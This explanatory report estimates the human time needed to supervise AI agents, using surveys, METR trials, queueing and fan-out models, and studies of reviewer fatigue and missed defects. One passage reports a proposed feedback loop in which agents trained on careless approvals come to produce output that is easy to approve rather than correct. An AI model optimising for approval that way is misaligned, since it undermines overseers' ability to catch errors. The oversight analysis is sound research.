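| Debugging | 1.7 | Corrections |
| Other, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 | Corrections |

The survey's categories only loosely match the ones used here. It has no separate category for approvals. It also covers AI tools of all kinds, so asking a chatbot for a third version of a letter counts as botsitting even though no agent is involved. But the 6.4 hours exclude time spent building agents and learning to use AI, which took another 27% of people's time with AI. Some of that time may be upkeep, which belongs in fixed work.

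The answers about small items are probably rough. In the middle group of users, who use AI for 20–49% of their working time, 30% clean up after AI at least once a week, including 8% who do so every day, and each incident takes 22 minutes. If "every day" means five times a week and the rest of the 30% clean up once a week, the average is about 14 minutes a week per user, which is more than the 12 minutes the survey gives for cleaning up, switching tools and everything else in the last row.

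People also said that AI automation saved them roughly 11 hours a week. In *The hidden work of making AI usable*, Glean, the company behind the survey, compares the 6.4 hours with those 11 and concludes that other work offsets more than half of the time saved. But people may have already subtracted the time they spent checking. If writing a report used to take three hours and now takes one, including half an hour of checking, the saving is two hours, and subtracting the half hour again would count it twice. Depending on how people understood the question, the net saving could be between 4.6 and 11 hours a week.

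The 11 hours may not be a direct estimate either. Workers said AI automated 27% of their output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. If the figure came from that percentage, it assumes that the automated output used to take as much time per unit, on average, as the rest.

Some of the checking also existed before AI, since managers have always briefed junior staff and corrected their drafts. If a manager used to spend two hours a week on an assistant's drafts and now spends three on an AI's, all three hours belong in the supervision workload, but AI has added only one. The survey has no comparable figure from before people used AI, so it can't show how much of the workload AI added.

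Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), a press release, blames a lack of context for reducing the gains from AI, and Glean sells workplace software that supplies AI with a company's context. This commercial interest is a good reason to look for independent confirmation, although it doesn't make the answers wrong, and the research team included academics from several universities. The survey dates from December 2025 and January 2026, and its sample leans towards senior people, the technology sector and heavy users of AI.

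In a survey by the consultancy BCG (2026), nearly half of respondents similarly reported spending more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. But this result compares two amounts of time without giving either. Someone who spends two hours directing AI and one hour doing the work would give the same answer as someone who spends 20 hours and 10.

### How wrong people can be about their own time

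In early 2025, METR ran a trial that shows how much people's impressions of their speed can differ from recorded times. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers recorded how long each task took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them faster. METR (2026) puts their average overestimate at 40 percentage points, which implies they thought AI had saved them about a fifth of their time.

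Agents have improved a lot since the trial, so its results for the tools are out of date. Its lesson about self-reports still applies, but only to some questions. The developers had to compare the time they spent with the time they would have spent without AI, which they could only estimate. The 11 hours saved in the Glean survey depend on the same kind of comparison. The 6.4 hours of botsitting don't, because people only had to recall what they did, so there is no reason to expect an error of 40 points there.

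METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

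METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks that they wanted to do with AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The data therefore leaves out the tasks where AI helps most.

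Developers' expectations do contain some information. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. People may therefore be able to tell which jobs take more of their time, even when they misjudge by how much. A company could use its staff's impressions to choose which tasks to time with a stopwatch.

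In the second trial, some developers also found it hard to report their time because they worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy. If a task takes an hour from start to finish and the developer spends 50 minutes of it on other work, the supervision took ten minutes, but he could reasonably report 60. METR considers its timings unreliable for people who run several agents at once. METR (2026) lists automated analysis of agents' transcripts as an alternative. Transcripts would show when the developer typed a reply, but not how long he thought about it or what he did elsewhere.

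METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They reported a median threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. The most common fault in the data was that people's shares of working time added up to too much. METR flagged people whose answers totaled at least 150% of their time, even at the low end of each range they gave. A company that asks its staff to divide their week among the seven terms should therefore add a category for all other work and make the answers sum to the hours they worked.

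### Anthropic's study of its own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on records. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), it combined personnel files, logs of agents' activity, calendars, messages and hiring managers' scorecards with interviews of 17 employees. An earlier study by Anthropic (2025) used a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 interviews and usage logs. None of the four figures in the newer study that resemble measures of supervision actually measures it.

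By August 2026, interactive agents, which employees direct, ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. This ratio measures how long the agents ran, so it would be the same if they needed half as much help.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Hochstein (2026) explains in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the calculation converts the agents' output into words at 0.75 words per token and assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The estimate varies greatly between departments.

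| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours, so engineers don't read it all. Someone who did nothing else for 40 hours would read 9% of it. The figures show that full review is impossible, and a company could multiply them by the share its staff read to estimate their actual reading time. That estimate would still leave out the time people need to check a claim or test code, which can take much longer than reading it.

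"Meta-work" includes building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring their work. Its share rose from 10% to 22%, but press accounts differ on what these percentages measure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes them as shares of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, reports that employees spend 22% of their time managing agents, which would be almost nine hours of a 40-hour week.

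Reading the figure as a share of sessions fits the method better. Bot Mutiny adds that the figure comes from an analysis of chat summaries, and a summary can show what a session was about but not how much of the working day it took. The share of sessions and the share of time can differ widely. Suppose 22 of an employee's 100 sessions are meta-work. If those take ten minutes each and the others take 40, meta-work is 7% of the time in sessions. If they take an hour each and the others take ten minutes, it is 63%. Neither calculation includes work outside sessions, such as talking with a colleague about an agent's mistake.

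Meta-work also doesn't cover all the supervision within sessions. An engineer who asks Claude for code and then reads and corrects it is supervising, but the session is about the code. The rise in meta-work's share from 10% to 22% is therefore better evidence of a change in how people supervise than of an increase in supervision time. The share was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%.

For the fourth figure, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person, but the same article's summary line gives the figure as 80% of session delays. If sessions had few delays, 80% of them could be a couple of minutes. Dominguez takes the figure to mean that the agent sits idle for 80% of an interactive session. Hochstein's account supports this reading, since he notes that agents spend more time waiting for people than working, which wouldn't follow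 from a share of delays alone.

Even so, the log doesn't show what the person did while the agent waited. He may have spent the whole time reading its output and thinking about a reply, or he may have been at lunch. The 80% figure, like OpenAI's figures on how often its researchers intervene, shows that agents depend on people but not how many hours people spend supervising them.

Anthropic's calendar data show that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who manage nobody spend 16% more. Some of the increase may be coordination work, but the company also grew quickly, and a calendar seldom shows how much of a meeting was about agents. Anthropic sells the agents in the study, and Bot Mutiny cites outside researchers who question the motives behind the report. Anthropic's staff also use agents far more than most people do, so these percentages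 wouldn't apply to another company even if they measured supervision.

### A four-week measurement plan

No single method covers the whole workload, but a company can choose the best data source for each part and then use work sampling to check the total.

| Term | Best source for the count | Best source for the minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Review, *R* | Review log, by stratum | Direct timing of about 25 reviews per stratum |
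| Exceptions, *E* | Log of cases that agents hand back | Direct timing, with short and long cases separate |
| Approvals, *A* | Permission log | Direct timing, plus a low and a high figure for lost attention |
| Recorded corrections, *C* | Tickets | A time field on the ticket |
| Silent corrections, *S* | Saved output compared with the final version, plus an observer's list | The observer's timings |
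| Fixed work, *F* | Change log, tickets and calendar for the past 26 weeks | Direct timing of a few jobs, and a diary for reading logs |
| Coordination, *K* | A diary entry for each conflict, naming the agents involved | The same diary |

**Week 1** is for preparation. The company writes down which label each kind of work gets, and two people label the same 50 invented cases to see where they disagree. It starts saving the agents' drafts, adds a field for minutes to its correction tickets and checks that the logs record actions that didn't need approval. It also searches the last 26 weeks of records for fixed work, because four weeks can easily pass without a new model arriving.

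Timing starts in **week 2**. The company has four review strata: foreign-currency invoices, other invoices, tickets and code changes. At the average times in the weekly table, observing 25 reviews of each takes about 16 hours, including more than 12 hours for code changes. Long invoice exceptions are rare, at about six a week, so the bookkeeper should time every one until the end of week 4. From week 2 on, people also keep the two diaries and answer the random prompts. If the company expects an 80% response rate, it needs to send 362 prompts to get 289 answers.

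**Weeks 2 and 3** are for finding silent corrections. An observer follows support tickets to provide the second list for capture–recapture, while someone else reads a sample of people's edits to the agent's drafts. Observation takes the most time of any part of the plan. One full-time observer works 80 hours over the two weeks, while all the random prompts together take little more than an hour. If observing all three agents would take too long, the observer should concentrate on the support agent, which accounts for about half of the time spent on silent corrections in the example.

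At the end of **Week 4**, the company compares the two estimates. It multiplies the counts by the mean minutes, adds the seven terms and leaves out the hours of anyone who didn't get prompts, such as the warehouse packer. Suppose the total is 100 hours for the ten people. If 25% of the random answers were about agents, the two estimates agree, although a margin of 20 hours either way could hide a sizeable omission.

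If the share is 35%, work sampling gives 140 hours, with a range of about 118 to 162, and the sum is missing some supervision time. The labels on the answers can show what was left out. For example, if 29 of the 289 answers were "planning a task with an agent", planning takes a tenth of the ten people's time, or 40 hours a week, which explains the whole gap. The company should then add planning as an eighth term and time it directly. If no label stands out, the mean times are more likely to be wrong, and the company should time more of the long cases before changing anything else.

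## How many people does the weekly total require?

A company converts hours into staff by dividing the weekly total by the hours each person can spend on agents. Someone who works a 40-hour week also goes to meetings, takes training courses and answers email. The three agents need about 100 hours a week, so if each person has 30 hours left for them, the company needs about 3.3 people. It would need 2.5 if each person could spend all 40 hours on agents.

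Absences raise the figure again. If each person is away for seven weeks a year because of holidays and illness, the company needs 100 ÷ 30 × 52 ÷ 45, or about 3.9 people. But if the 30 hours are an average over the whole year, they already account for absences, and the answer stays at 3.3.

The company may not need to hire anyone. Ten employees already supervise the agents alongside their other duties, and 100 hours is a third of their combined 300 usable hours.

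### Skills and busy weeks

The figure of 3.3 people assumes that anyone can supervise any agent, but a bookkeeper can't judge a code change. The invoice agent needs 32 hours a week from people who know bookkeeping, the support agent needs 31 from support staff, and the coding agent needs 34 from engineers. Each total is slightly more than the 30 hours one person can supply. If the company used full-time supervisors who could each cover only one agent, it would need two per agent, or six people, and many of their hours would go unused. Spreading the work over existing staff avoids this.

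In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) define capacity as the time of the few people who can review the work, not as headcount. If only one engineer may approve changes to the customer database, hiring two more without that permission adds no capacity for those requests.

Averages over the whole company can also hide a shortage. Suppose the number of invoices rises from 2,000 to 3,000 a week at the end of the month. The total rises by only 15%, from 100 hours to 115, but the time needed from bookkeepers rises by 47%, from 32 hours to 47.

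A company that staffs for the average week will be short of people in many weeks. It could instead staff each skill for the level that only one week in ten exceeded over the past six months. That level accounts for variation between weeks, while the earlier high estimate of 138 hours allows for errors in measuring the average. If the true average is 138 hours, the extra work comes every week and there are no quiet weeks for catching up.

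The forecast also has to look further ahead than the time it takes to hire and train a supervisor. Google's *Introduction*, a chapter on how the company runs its computer systems, similarly calls for demand forecasts that look further ahead than the time it takes to add computing capacity.

### Work that can wait

Busy weeks are easier to handle if people can postpone some of the work. Google separates alerts, which require immediate action, from tickets, which can wait a few days without causing damage. The company supervising the agents can sort its supervision work in a similar way.

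| Can it wait? | Work | Minutes per week (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No, because an agent has stopped | Exceptions and approvals | 1,805 |
| Depends on the harm | Corrections and coordination | 1,280 |
| Usually, for a few days | Review and fixed work | 2,930 |

How long a review can wait depends on its purpose. A sample for estimating the error rate is as useful on Friday as on Monday, and a freight charge in the wrong account can wait until the end of the month, but a check meant to stop a wrong payment has to happen before the money leaves the bank. Code review, which takes 1,200 of the 2,930 minutes in the last row, delays the release of a change, although the agent can start on another one in the meantime.

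In the month-end week, the invoice agent needs an extra 895 minutes of supervision, including 280 for exceptions and approvals and 490 for review. The bookkeepers have to find time right away for the exceptions and approvals, which take nearly five extra hours, and for urgent repairs. They may be able to spread the eight hours of extra review over the following week.

### How long agents wait for a person

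Suppose one person with 2,400 minutes a week answers all the exceptions and approvals of the three agents and does no other work. The 300 requests (185 exceptions and 115 approvals) take 1,805 minutes, which leaves the person almost ten hours free. Agents still have to wait, because several requests can arrive at once and the person can't use earlier idle time to answer them.

The simplest queueing model, called M/M/1, gives an estimate of the wait. It assumes that requests arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and that one person handles them one at a time in order of arrival. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, which has many short cases and a few long ones. The person's utilisation, *ρ*, is 1,805 ÷ 2,400 = 0.752, and the mean handling time, *m*, is 1,805 ÷ 300 = 6.0 minutes. The mean wait before the person starts on a request is

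*ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*) × *m* = 0.752 ÷ 0.248 × 6.0 ≈ 18 minutes

If the number of requests rises by 20%, utilisation rises to 90% and the mean wait triples.

| Requests per week | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 300 | 75% | 18 minutes |
| 360 | 90% | 56 minutes |
| 380 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 400 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Some requests wait much longer than the mean. The model predicts that 6% of requests wait more than an hour when there are 300 a week, and 34% when there are 360.

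Long cases lengthen the wait for everyone behind them. Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula, which multiplies the M/M/1 wait by (1 + *c*²) ÷ 2, where *c*² is the variance of the handling times divided by the square of their mean. Under M/M/1, *c*² is 1, so the factor has no effect. If the invoice exceptions take either 4 or 44 minutes and every other request takes the average time for its kind, *c*² is about 1.2 for the company's requests and the mean wait is 20 minutes.

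The six disputed deliveries, at 44 minutes each, make up 2% of the requests but account for almost half of that wait. If a second bookkeeper handled them, the mean wait for the other requests would fall from 20 minutes to 7.

For the same reason, AI can save work and still lengthen the wait. In an invented example by Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an average of an hour by hand and 51 minutes with AI, including long repairs to a few of the AI-assisted tasks. If one task arrives every two hours on average, the mean wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. AI shortens the wait when tasks arrive often enough. At nine tasks every ten hours, the mean wait is about five hours by hand and three with AI.

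Bursts of requests lengthen waits, as long cases do. John Kingman's approximation replaces the 1 in (1 + *c*²) with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. This measure equals 1 for random arrivals and more for bursts. If it were 4, for example because the agents process the day's invoices in a few large batches, the company's mean wait would be about 47 minutes instead of 20. These estimates cover only working hours, so a request that arrives at midnight also waits until morning.

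*SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on agents, uses the version of the model for several people who share a queue. If the company added a second full-time person who could answer every kind of request, the mean wait would fall from 18 minutes to about one. Requests would take up only 38% of the two people's time, leaving 2,995 minutes for the 2,930 minutes of review and fixed work. If they put that work aside whenever a request came in, the agents would hardly wait and the two people would seldom be idle. However, they would have only 65 minutes to cover the time they would lose to interruptions.

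It also requires two people who understand invoices, customers and code. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) similarly assumes that all the experts who handle escalated tasks are interchangeable. It says its results extend to different skills if those skills are nested, meaning that senior staff can do everything junior staff can. Bookkeeping and programming aren't nested. With a separate queue for each skill, one person can be idle while requests pile up for another, so waits are longer than in a shared queue with the same total capacity.

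### How many agents can one person run?

Researchers who study robots have a short formula for the number of machines one person can operate effectively at once, which they call *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it in a way that amounts to

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. If a coding agent runs for 25 minutes and then needs an engineer for five minutes, the fan-out is 25 ÷ 5 + 1 = 6. While the engineer deals with one agent, the other five keep working.

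Olsen and Goodrich point out several limits. More robots don't help if there are only two places to send them, and an operator has to remember what each robot is doing. People who distrust a robot step in before it needs help, which shortens the measured neglect time. Making a robot slower also lengthens its neglect time. An agent that worked at half speed would run for 50 minutes at a stretch and have a fan-out of 11, but 11 slow agents would get no more done than six fast ones.

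The formula also assumes that machines need help one after another. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help single robots needed while practising tasks such as handling a test tube. It didn't test ten robots together, but calculated from these times that one person looking after ten would be busy 9% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. Even for the most demanding task, the fan-out formula would allow more than 30 robots. But the paper warns that these averages put no limit on how many robots call for help at once or how long they wait.

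Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine that needs help waits while the operator is helping another one or hasn't noticed. If the coding agent waits five minutes on average, its fan-out falls from 6 to 25 ÷ 10 + 1 = 3.5.

They tested this with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Problems that the operator hadn't noticed caused 63% of the delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting times reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% with the most automated version of the software, which armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, and by up to 67% with less automated versions. Only three people used each version,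 so the percentages are rough. An agent that sends a clear notification when it gets stuck should avoid some of the delay from unnoticed problems, but it won't send one if it doesn't detect that it is doing the wrong thing.

Later tests by Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Fan-Out Revisited*, also found that the two most common fan-out formulas overestimated how many robots people could run. The paper replaces neglect time with two quantities, how long the robot can manage alone and how long the person thinks it can. The time the robot can manage alone sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the two times grows. For example, an engineer who checks the coding agent after 10 minutes, when it could have run for 25, can supervise 10 ÷ 5 + 1 = 3 agents instead of 6.

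*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports three experiments in which the new formula again predicted fan-out better than the old ones. People could run more machines by directing them in groups, but they could not see or steer each one as well.

There is less evidence on software agents. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers at a Microsoft research organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight typically ran three sessions. They then gave 16 developers sets of six short programming tasks, with and without a tool that helped them divide up the work and showed which agent needed attention. The tool raised the average peak number of agents from 2.3 to 3.3 and the number of completed tasks from 4.2 to 5.7, but it didn't significantly improve the developers' sense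 of control.

These numbers are well below six, but they aren't an upper limit, because six short tasks can't keep many agents busy. One developer interviewed also described handing small, separate problems to 20 cloud sessions. A company is better off measuring neglect, interaction and waiting times for its own agents than adopting anyone else's number.

### Two formulas for review capacity

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes a condition for any institution that relies on human review:

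*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

*V* is the number of outputs that people must review in a period, *L* is the time needed to review each one properly, and *C* is the reviewers' available time. The coding agent makes 40 changes a week that take 30 minutes each to review, so *V* × *L* is 1,200 minutes. If the engineers have only 900 minutes, the coverage ratio, *C* ÷ (*V* × *L*), is 75%. They can either review 30 of the changes properly or spend an average of 22.5 minutes on each of the 40.

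Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, but its arithmetic is hard to dispute. The assumption that the load grows by a fixed percentage every year, while hiring adds capacity in a straight line at best, is more open to question. At 30% annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. At 15%, the delay would be about five years.

The argument concerns places such as patent offices and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work. Naito therefore favours limits on submissions. In 2026, for example, arXiv, a server for research papers, introduced a limit of two submissions a month per person. A limit per person doesn't cap the total if more people submit, and a limit per agent has the same problem at a company that keeps adding agents. But the company decides how much work its agents get, so it can cap the total directly.

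Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee short waits. The person who answers 360 requests a week has enough time for all of them, but requests still wait almost an hour on average.

Shah's guide for the vendor Augment Code turns the same idea into a number of agents:

agents = (team hours × oversight cap − hours reviewing people's code) ÷ hours per agent

The product team has eight engineers, who work a total of 320 hours a week. Shah caps oversight at 25% of that time, or 80 hours, and subtracts 40 for reviewing code that people wrote, which leaves 40 for supervising agents. Each agent takes 12 hours of supervision a week, so the team can supervise 40 ÷ 12 = 3.3 agents, rounded down to three. These inputs are illustrative. According to the guide, the result holds only if incidents caused by agents don't overload the engineers on call.

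The cap affects the number of agents more than anything the team could measure. Raising it from 25% to 50% leaves 120 hours for agents instead of 40, enough for ten agents. The formula covers only review and governance, which take 23 of the 34 hours a week needed to supervise the company's coding agent. With 100 hours available, the company would plan for four such agents but have time for only two.

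Shah treats 50% as the absolute maximum and takes this figure from Google, which applies it to all the operational work, such as tickets and manual tasks, done by the engineers who keep its services running. Google's *Eliminating Toil* explains that such work tends to expand until it fills everyone's time. Google measures how the engineers spend their hours. If operational work exceeds half, it sends the excess back to the developers who built the service or adds staff without adding duties.

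The cap is meant to protect time for improvements that reduce future operational work. It is a management rule, and neither chapter gives evidence that half is the right share for people who supervise agents. Google's way of enforcing the cap may be more useful to copy than the number. If the team that built the invoice agent had to handle any exceptions above an agreed limit, it would have a strong reason to fix their causes.

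### When there is more work than capacity

Reid and colleagues propose that organisations set workload limits before reviewers become overloaded. These "reviewer capacity thresholds" define the most work a reviewer can sustain in a given period at each level of risk. The organisation tracks how long requests have been queuing, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how often they escalate or overrule the agent. It also plants errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow the agents down, pause those with low priority or add reviewers.

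They give no numbers for the limits, so a company has to set its own. Suppose the bookkeepers have 2,100 minutes a week for the invoice agent. That is enough for a normal week, which takes 1,910, but the month-end week takes 2,805, or 705 too many.

**Slowing the agent** would mean holding back nearly 800 of the 3,000 invoices, because each invoice takes about 0.9 minutes of supervision on top of the fixed work. A normal week has only 190 minutes to spare, so clearing the backlog would take almost four weeks, until about the next month-end. Pausing an agent altogether helps only if the overloaded people supervise it, so pausing the coding agent would give the bookkeepers no extra time.

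**Narrowing the agent's tasks** reduces the shortage only if people can do the removed tasks by hand in less time than it takes to supervise them, or if those tasks needn't be done at all. Supervising a foreign-currency invoice takes about four and a half minutes. If processing one by hand takes six, taking these invoices away from the agent would make the shortage worse.

Adding staff makes sense for a lasting shortage, but the people who are already overloaded have to spend time training the new bookkeeper. For a single busy week, it is more practical to borrow 12 hours from someone in the finance department who knows the work.

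**Accepting less review** is quickest. The bookkeepers could save 600 minutes by reading half of the 300 foreign-currency invoices instead of all of them, and the rest by reading 82 ordinary invoices instead of 135. The company should write down the new rates, who approved them and when they end. Otherwise review may be cut without anyone deciding to cut it, since busy reviewers let more work through unchecked in Bartolucci and Vivo's model.

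Exceptions and approvals need a separate rule, because cutting the review rate does not help an agent that has stopped to wait for an answer. *SARC* requires a time limit for each such request, based on how long the action stays reversible, and the system refuses the action if nobody answers in time. In its example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more fails if a manager doesn't answer within ten minutes. This is safer than letting the order through, but it requires enough staff. With 300 requests a week and one person to answer them, about half would wait longer than ten minutes, and the system would refuse many good orders.

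*SARC* also suggests teaching agents the rules in advance so that they attempt fewer forbidden actions. It argues that an overloaded team gains more from halving its requests than from adding staff, but that depends on the team's size. For one person with 360 requests a week, halving them would cut the mean wait from 56 minutes to 5, while adding a second person would cut it to less than 2. In a team of ten, halving the requests would shorten the wait far more than adding an eleventh person. Halving the requests also saves working time, unlike hiring.

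Postponing the decision makes the overload worse. If 420 requests arrive each week and the person can finish 400, the backlog reaches 200 after ten weeks. The number of requests can also grow. In Herbold's simulation, agents escalate more often as unresolved flaws build up in the code.

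## Does more supervision time mean better supervision?

Hours measure what supervision costs, not how many mistakes it prevents. Suppose four companies each have an agent that books 2,000 invoices a week. A review takes two minutes and a correction ten, and bookkeepers notice 80% of the errors in the invoices they read. The number of wrong invoices that get through is

*w* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

where *w* is the number of wrong invoices, *c* the share that people read and *d* the detection rate.

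| Agent and checks (invented) | Wrong invoices | Share read | Review and correction | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent, light checks | 10 | 5% | 3 hours | 10 |
| Unreliable agent, light checks | 100 | 4% | 3 hours | 97 |
| Fairly reliable agent, thorough checks | 20 | 60% | 42 hours | 10 |
| Very unreliable agent, partial checks | 200 | 45% | 42 hours | 128 |

People may spend only three hours a week on supervision because the agent is reliable or because they neglect the checks, and they may spend 42 hours because they review thoroughly or because a bad agent needs constant repair. The table also uses an assumed detection rate of 80% of errors for every bookkeeper, but experiments suggest that many reviewers notice far fewer.

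### How people missed hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find a coding agent's mistakes. The 36 participants, most of them intermediate programmers, each used the agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect: it passed the check but broke one of the requirements. Participants could finish only after their code passed the check, but the instructions warned that it covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

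The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%.

Most failures weren't due to a lack of checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required check, but in 23 of those they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. One function was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those they didn't realise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

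Participants were confident whether or not they had succeeded. After 34 of the 43 tasks in which they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They relied on plausible code and a passed check, which looked the same with or without a defect. One said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Reviewers' stated confidence is therefore a poor measure of the quality of their work.

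On average, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. The 10.8 minutes include the repair, so some of the extra time was spent correcting the code rather than reviewing it. Tasks that took longer also didn't always have more successful fixes. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a function for merging overlapping class times, and only one of 12 fixed its defect. They spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the function with the refunds, and nine of 12 fixed its defect.

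After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. Their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%, although they made extra checks just as often as before. More of their checks addressed the requirements, and they interpreted the results better. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people.

These rates may not carry over to ordinary work. The agent made a mistake in four of the six tasks, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than a bookkeeper whose agent is right 99% of the time. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 if a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, so the effect is uncertain. On the other hand, some participants made less effort because nothing important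 depended on the code, and people may take more care with real payments.

Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. This is another reason not to measure review time by activity in a software log.

### Habit and fatigue

Reviewers may also check less carefully as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people on open-source projects in 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30% to 37%, and the median time between when the code was submitted and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

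Those hours probably rose because the code waited longer, since reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. A company that treated the hours as review time would probably be wrong to conclude that people had become much more thorough. Yu and colleagues think reviewers were approving out of habit. Approval rates for human code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. However, the study did not measure whether the agents' code improved. If the code did improve, more approvals and fewer comments could be reasonable.

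Sending more decisions to a person can even reduce safety if that person gets tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A scoring system, which used an AI model for the unclear cases, rated each action's risk from 0 to 100, and all actions at or above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action was

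*r* = 1 − 0.02 × (*k* − *C*)

with a maximum of 1 and a minimum of 0.2. Here *k* is the number of actions reviewed so far and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches everything up to the 50th action, half of the dangerous actions by the 75th and only a fifth from the 90th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity, *C* | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
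|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If each review took a minute, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 would need 125 minutes to review every action and 90 minutes to review only the share that maximizes safety. The reviewer would stop more of the dangerous actions in the shorter session.

However, Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the finding that the safest share is below 100% follows from that assumption. The formula also leaves out rest. If three people, each with a capacity of 50, divided the 125 actions among themselves, nobody would review more than 42. Under the same formula, nobody would tire, and they would stop every dangerous action with the same 125 minutes of review. The simulation is a good argument against giving one person an unlimited number of approval requests,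 but it doesn't show that a company should send people 64% or 72% of its agents' actions.

### Does supervision wear down the skills it needs?

Lost skill takes longer to recover from than fatigue, which a break can cure. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People learn to judge work largely by doing it. Once an agent does the work, they get less practice at looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, so they become worse at noticing mistakes, and new staff may never learn how. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success when they train agents, so careless approvals could reward output that is easy to approve rather than correct.

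In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that an operator who only monitors a machine loses practice, but has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge noted that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have that experience. Monitoring for longer doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

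Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of colonoscopies (bowel examinations) performed by 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections, including differences between the patients in the two periods.

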